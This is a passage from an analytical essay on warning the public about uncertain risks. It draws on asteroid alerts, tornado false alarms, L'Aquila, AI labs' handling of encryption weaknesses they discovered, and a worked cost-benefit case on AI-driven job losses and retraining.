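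The threshold for planning missions had less influence. By most estimates the asteroid met it, but on 5 February SMPAG decided that specific recommendations would be premature and put off the question until the end of April or early May. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, the thresholds are guidance rather than orders, and the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting for the last observations. Waiting was sensible because the delay had a fixed end and was certain to bring better data, but few decisions about new technologies have either advantage.

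Officials were also cautious about what they told the public. NASA made few statements early on, to avoid "overdramatizing" a risk that would probably go away, and asked other organisations not to post maps of where the asteroid might land. The European Space Agency advised its partners to share the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. The orbit centres had published their estimates online all along, so nobody could accuse the agencies of hiding the number. Borzych counts over 75 news reports in four weeks.

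A written threshold covers only the harms its drafters had in mind. By June 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3%, but neither the network nor NASA's planetary defence office has been told to monitor lunar impacts, even though debris from one might damage satellites.

In May 2026 IAWN still listed only the two notices about 2024 YR4. The list will probably grow, because NASA expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can find now. Two asteroids in the past 25 years have had at least a 1% chance of causing local destruction or worse. If such cases increased tenfold too, there would be almost one a year, and nearly all of them would be false alarms.

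### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on telling the public of an uncertain risk, because about three quarters of American ones are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

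JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and got a different result. People's guesses about how often local warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. The deaths that Simmons and Sutter studied are a better measure than self-reports, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways they could not measure.

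An experiment can avoid that problem, though it is less realistic. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. The rate of false alarms varied between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, leading volunteers to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

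Even if false alarms make people less responsive, more warnings can still be better. Suppose a weather service warns of 70% of tornadoes and 60% of people take shelter when warned. Its warnings would get 42% of people facing a tornado to shelter. If it warned more readily, it might catch 90% of tornadoes but raise many more false alarms. It would still protect more people if at least 47% of people still took shelter when warned.

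None of this applies easily to a transformative technology. People in Oklahoma hear many tornado warnings and have minutes to respond to each. They might hear only a few warnings about a new technology in a lifetime, with years to respond and no clear moment when a warning proves false. The finding that people do better with a probability than with a warning alone is the most likely to apply.

### Admitting uncertainty

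Officials sometimes leave out the uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less if they mention it. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Across five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read a statistic on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw only the number. Others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the number might be higher or lower.

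People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers can see from a range how wrong the number might be, but if they read only that "there is some uncertainty", they have to guess. In 2023 John Kerr and several of the same researchers ran a similar study in multiple countries, and numerical ranges again did little to reduce trust.

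These studies covered quantities that statisticians can measure, such as unemployment, not forecasts over which experts disagree by a factor of 25. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts tends to harm trust more than error ranges and probabilities do. Someone who warns the public about AI can't avoid this harm by reporting only one side's estimate, since people will soon hear the other.

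People can also die when a reassuring message leaves out the uncertainty. In early 2009 the Italian city of L'Aquila had months of small earthquakes, and a laboratory technician alarmed residents by predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. Seismologists had good reason to reject the prediction. On 31 March the government's Civil Protection agency brought a group of experts to the city, largely to calm residents. Before the experts met, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the small tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

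A series of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely, not less, though the chance usually stays below 1%. Six days after officials reassured residents of L'Aquila, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed about 309 people. Many families there usually went outside after a tremor, but relatives of some of the dead testified that their families had stayed in that night because of the reassurance.

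In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. The prosecution had argued that they reassured people without grounds, not that they failed to predict the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts, but it upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

The officials had acted as if they had to either endorse the technician's alarm or deny the danger. They could have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and that people in old stone houses were most at risk. *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010), by the seismologists Thomas van Stiphout, Stefan Wiemer and Warner Marzocchi, supports such a message. They calculated that evacuating the whole city would not have been worth the cost, and suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings.

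### Fear of AI and attention to its present harms

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Later that month, members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI objected to such language at an event in New York, according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

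They had different objections. Joelle Barral, who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, a company the warnings are about, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and preferred to invest in science. The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of the world or nothing much, which leaves out the serious but recoverable harms in between. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that "someone else can also shout very loudly" and wanted speakers to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

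Bengio's advice is compatible with warning people about extinction. If Coxon was right about what developers believe, the public has a strong interest in knowing it, and a speaker can report that belief without presenting it as established fact. Barral's point is harder to accept as it stands, because public concern often gets the science funded.

A related worry is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which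 already concerned them much more.

This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. But a few headlines in a survey can't show whether years of such coverage would change how legislators use their limited time or how funders use their limited money. A hearing on extinction might still replace one on disinformation, even if voters care about both.

### Warning people without helping attackers

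Unlike a warning about an asteroid, a public warning about a security weakness can help someone exploit it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They told the American government privately. The harm from an attack would probably be recoverable, but publishing a full description of the weaknesses could make attacks much more likely.

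The public learned about the discoveries in a confusing order. On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attack posed no practical threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that two days later three government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It was not clear whether the officials meant the result Anthropic had just published.

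Investors sold Bitcoin and bought shares in cybersecurity companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official saying that people "don't need to hoard food". Security experts had trouble judging how serious the threat was. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that they agreed there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should switch quickly anyway.

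On 5 December the two companies cleared up some of this in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the published result and did not affect the American government's new standards. They would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected systems, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

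Much of the confusion over the cryptography warnings came from their timing. Several bodies issued them over six days, and the statement explaining how they were related came last. The three asteroid centres, by contrast, had compared their results before the network sent out one notice with one number.

Withholding the methods is easier to defend, because people can protect themselves by switching to the new standards without knowing how an attack works. Suppose the switch would take 24 months, and attackers who knew the method could do $1 billion of damage a month until everyone had finished. Publishing the method might frighten people into finishing in 18 months, but attackers would have it from the start and do $18 billion of damage. If the companies keep it secret, the expected damage is $24 billion multiplied by the chance that attackers discover it right away, so secrecy is better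 unless that chance is above 75%.

For an ordinary software flaw, publication can be better than secrecy. If publication led everyone to install a fix within two weeks, the damage would be only $0.5 billion. Secrecy would then be worse if attackers had more than about a 2% chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat, and both companies have an interest in seeming powerful as well as responsible. Still, unlike the officials in L'Aquila, the companies combined the reassurance with advice on what to do, and they are following that advice themselves at some expense.

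People also disagree about whether the research itself should slow down. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times story, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked both companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that co-ordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*, reports that the NSA denies slowing AI.

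The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, would restrict disclosure but not research. In Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she welcomes careful disclosure when people need time to repair their systems. But she argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stopped, their rivals might find the same weaknesses and tell no one. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

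The same reasoning limits secrecy, since the more likely others are to find the weaknesses, the less the companies gain by withholding them. The companies could promise now to publish their methods once most important systems have switched, so that independent cryptographers could check whether the warning was justified. Even then, the companies would have to consider that publication would help spies read the old messages they have already copied.

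## A case worked through: job losses from AI

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push American unemployment to 10–20%. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that governments and AI companies should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so even 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work.

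Americans have recovered from unemployment above 10% before, most recently after the pandemic layoffs of 2020, so this would be a serious but probably recoverable harm. Amodei also feared that ordinary people would lose their political influence if the economy no longer needed their work. That loss could be permanent, and the case for preparing for it would need different arguments.

### Amodei's forecast and the case against it

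Amodei has changed the forecast several times since, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people may spend all their time on the other 10% and get ten times as much done. In June he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

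Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. He did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. In September the company set out three scenarios for American jobs, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) gives the loss in its title as the maximum over four years.

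Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think job losses on the scale Amodei forecast are unlikely because adoption is slow. Before a company can replace workers with a new model, someone has to build a product around it, and the company has to reorganise its work and deal with regulation. Low unemployment in 2026 fits this account, but it refutes only the earliest version of Amodei's forecast, whose five years run until May 2030.

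### What the measurements show

The most detailed evidence of a change comes from payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked a fixed set of American firms that together employed 3.5–5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%.

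For every 100 young workers they started with, the more exposed occupations now have 89 and the less exposed ones have 110. The economists report this as a 19% gap, because 89 is 19% below 110, but nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

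Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this decline. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which slowed hiring in general. In a separate note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that higher rates are a poor explanation for a decline that falls so heavily on entry-level jobs.

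Earlier recessions give another reason for doubt. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and found that young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. But young workers in the same industries had relative declines of about 15% and 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before chatbots. In those earlier cases, unlike the recent one, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too.

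The best test would compare employers that use AI with similar employers that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The results rule out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The study also found the decline among young workers, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, which is hard to explain if chatbots caused it.

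American evidence suggests the opposite. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring. That study inferred adoption from job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture the use of a general tool like a chatbot. But their own records stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone.

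Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among recent graduates using national survey data for the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This is consistent with the payroll findings, because someone who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and never be counted as unemployed.

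White-collar employment as a whole has been weak. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend implies. The researchers who made the estimate say that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Few employers are laying people off. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs thinks a wave of AI layoffs is only delayed and expects another year of low hiring and low firing.

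Call centres are a more direct test, since answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any quarter since 2009. In the middle-income countries studied, about half of the call centre workers who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move to better-paid fields such as technical support.

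Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centres, is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Some of that growth may be work that rich countries sent abroad, in which case it would be weak evidence of whether AI reduces the total number of these jobs worldwide.

So AI is probably costing some people their first office job, but the losses are still far below Amodei's forecast.

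### What only adoption can reveal

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work on learning by use, lists the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. The Danish survey illustrates why, since it found tasks that nobody could have counted in advance. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

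The effect on careers will take longest to see. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9% less at first and needed roughly ten years to catch up, largely by moving to better employers. If employers go on hiring few juniors, today's graduates may find such moves harder, and firms may run short of experienced staff in the 2030s. Firms could then hire more juniors, but those recruits would need years to gain the missing experience.

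### The preparations on offer

Better data are the cheapest preparation, and work on them has already begun. Anthropic publishes figures on how people in different occupations use its models, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues have released a public set of indicators. The United States most needs a record that links each employer's use of AI to its hiring, as the Danish study did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics spends about $700 million a year in total, so a survey to build that record might cost tens of millions. The survey would be useful even if AI took no jobs, because officials could use it to study productivity and pay.

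A law extending unemployment insurance costs a government almost nothing until people need the benefits. If five million people each drew 26 extra weeks of benefits at about $450 a week, the bill would be nearly $60 billion. Longer benefits keep some people out of work slightly longer. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found in *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance Over the Business Cycle* (2012) that each extra month of benefits in Germany lengthened joblessness by about three days.

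Wage insurance, one of Amodei's proposals, pays people part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. An American scheme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the scheme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits. A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s found much smaller effects, so the American result may not hold everywhere.

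Neither kind of insurance would help the people in the payroll study much. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits and has no old wage to insure. A law that extends benefits when unemployment rises also wouldn't take effect if hiring slowed but unemployment stayed at 4.2%. To address this kind of harm, a government would need to tie some of its help to the hiring of young people.

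Income support would reach them, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, whether or not AI took any jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave such payments to 1,000 people with low incomes for three years. Recipients worked only a little over an hour a week less than the comparison group, but the payments did not lead to better jobs. Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on AI companies' revenue from their models to help spread the gains. On $1 trillion of revenue, that would raise $30 billion, or 1% of the cost of paying every adult.

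Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A million such jobs at $60,000 each would cost $60 billion a year. In *What Works?* (2018), a review of over 200 studies, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found that public job schemes seldom helped people find ordinary work afterwards. This failing matters less if the jobs are worth doing for their own sake, as care for the elderly may be.

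### Does retraining work?

Retraining is the most commonly proposed preparation, and it is a central part of Rubin's plan for measures that bring benefits whether or not the feared harm arrives. Rubin would start with people who are already unemployed and train them for service jobs. Trials can test whether this brings an immediate benefit.

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports on the largest American trial, in which researchers randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of government help. Personal help from employment staff raised earnings but, discouragingly, adding money for training did not raise them further within 30 months. However, many people without that money found training elsewhere, so the trial was a better test of extra funding than of training itself.

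Training for particular industries has done much better. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* and found earnings gains of 12–34%. These programmes work with employers who need staff, and they select applicants who seem likely to finish. Most of their trainees had low-paid jobs or none, so a 45-year-old accountant might gain less.

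Workers displaced by trade, who can get retraining under a federal scheme, are probably the closest match to workers displaced by AI. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years. But a 2012 evaluation by Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet, which compared participants with similar workers outside the scheme, found that it cost society more than it returned.

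Good results for trainees can overstate the overall benefit of retraining. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 235 local areas in France, varying the share of young jobseekers who got help finding work from one area to another. The help worked at first, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who didn't get it. This was especially so where jobs were scarce, as they would be in the situation the retraining is meant for.

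### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI might put five million Americans out of work over a few years, and each would lose $150,000 of future earnings, or $750 billion in total. A government could spend $3 billion now on courses, teachers and agreements with employers. If the losses came, the government would train a million people at $10,000 each, and each would earn $5,000 more a year for five years. After paying for the courses, the gain would be $15,000 a person, or $15 billion in total. The break-even probability is $3 billion / $15 billion, or 20%.

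Making each assumption twice as unfavourable gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Setting up costs $6 billion instead of $3 billion | 40% |
| 500,000 people train instead of a million | 40% |
| Each course costs $20,000 instead of $10,000 | 60% |
| Each trainee gains $12,500 instead of $25,000 | Over 100%, so never worthwhile |

The gain per trainee matters most, and estimates of it differ between studies. With Hyman's figure of $50,000, the break-even probability falls to 7.5%. If training adds nothing to earnings, as in the large trial, the government should not build the system even if the losses are certain to come.

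This is a problem for Rubin's argument as well. If the courses work, the government could train 200,000 people who are unemployed today, gain $3 billion and cover the setup cost before AI takes any jobs. If they don't work, the system provides neither that immediate benefit nor protection against later job losses, so the two benefits are not separate reasons to build it.

A trial would therefore be worth paying for first. Suppose the chance of the job losses is 10%, and the gain per trainee is equally likely to be $50,000 or nothing. The system would lose $1.5 billion on average, so the government should not build it. If a trial could show which figure was right, it would have an even chance of finding that the system was worth $1 billion, so the trial would be worth up to $500 million. A trial that trained 5,000 former office workers at $10,000 each would cost $50 million. There is good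 reason to start it now, because earnings take several years to measure and the trial would have to finish in time.

Even with the original figures, the whole programme would recover only 2% of the $750 billion. Most of the protection would have to come from benefits or new jobs.

### What the four positions recommend

Someone who follows expected value would pay for the data, the trial and the law on benefits, but would build the full retraining system only if the chance of losses was above the break-even point. Karnofsky gave job losses low priority in 2016, partly because he expected them to come gradually. The measurements so far support that expectation, although gradual losses may still be large.

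Defenders of precaution against serious harm would not wait for an estimate of how likely job losses are. The threat passes Resnik's test of plausibility, since there is a mechanism and some evidence for it. But Resnik also requires measures to be effective, and most general retraining has not been. Supporters of the Wingspread statement might add that AI companies should have to show how their products affect employment, at least by sharing data on how customers use them. A limit on replacing workers would be harder to justify, because it would also take away cheaper services that people value.

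Those who reserve precaution for catastrophe would use cost-benefit analysis here and mostly agree with the first group. The exception is a guaranteed minimum income for people who lose their jobs, which Gardiner's conditions may support. If Rubin is right that mass unemployment would destroy democracy, they would have to treat job losses from AI as a possible catastrophe.

People who prefer to wait and build resilience would put the data first and strengthen benefits, which help people who lose their jobs for any reason. Even ITIF would help workers who have to change jobs. The danger of waiting is reacting too late, since the 19% gap opened while unemployment stayed low.

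All four are therefore compatible with better data, a retraining trial and benefits that expand when people need them. None provides a strong case for banning AI from office work. They differ on whether to pay for a large response before the losses arrive. At a 10% chance of losses and a gain of $25,000 per trainee, building the retraining system has a negative expected value. Minimax regret favours building it, because the $3 billion the government could lose is smaller than the $12 billion net gain it could miss. Better data may narrow the range of probabilities, and a trial may settle whether the courses work. Even if the trial confirmed the $25,000 gain, officials would still have to decide how much to pay for protection that will probably be unnecessary.
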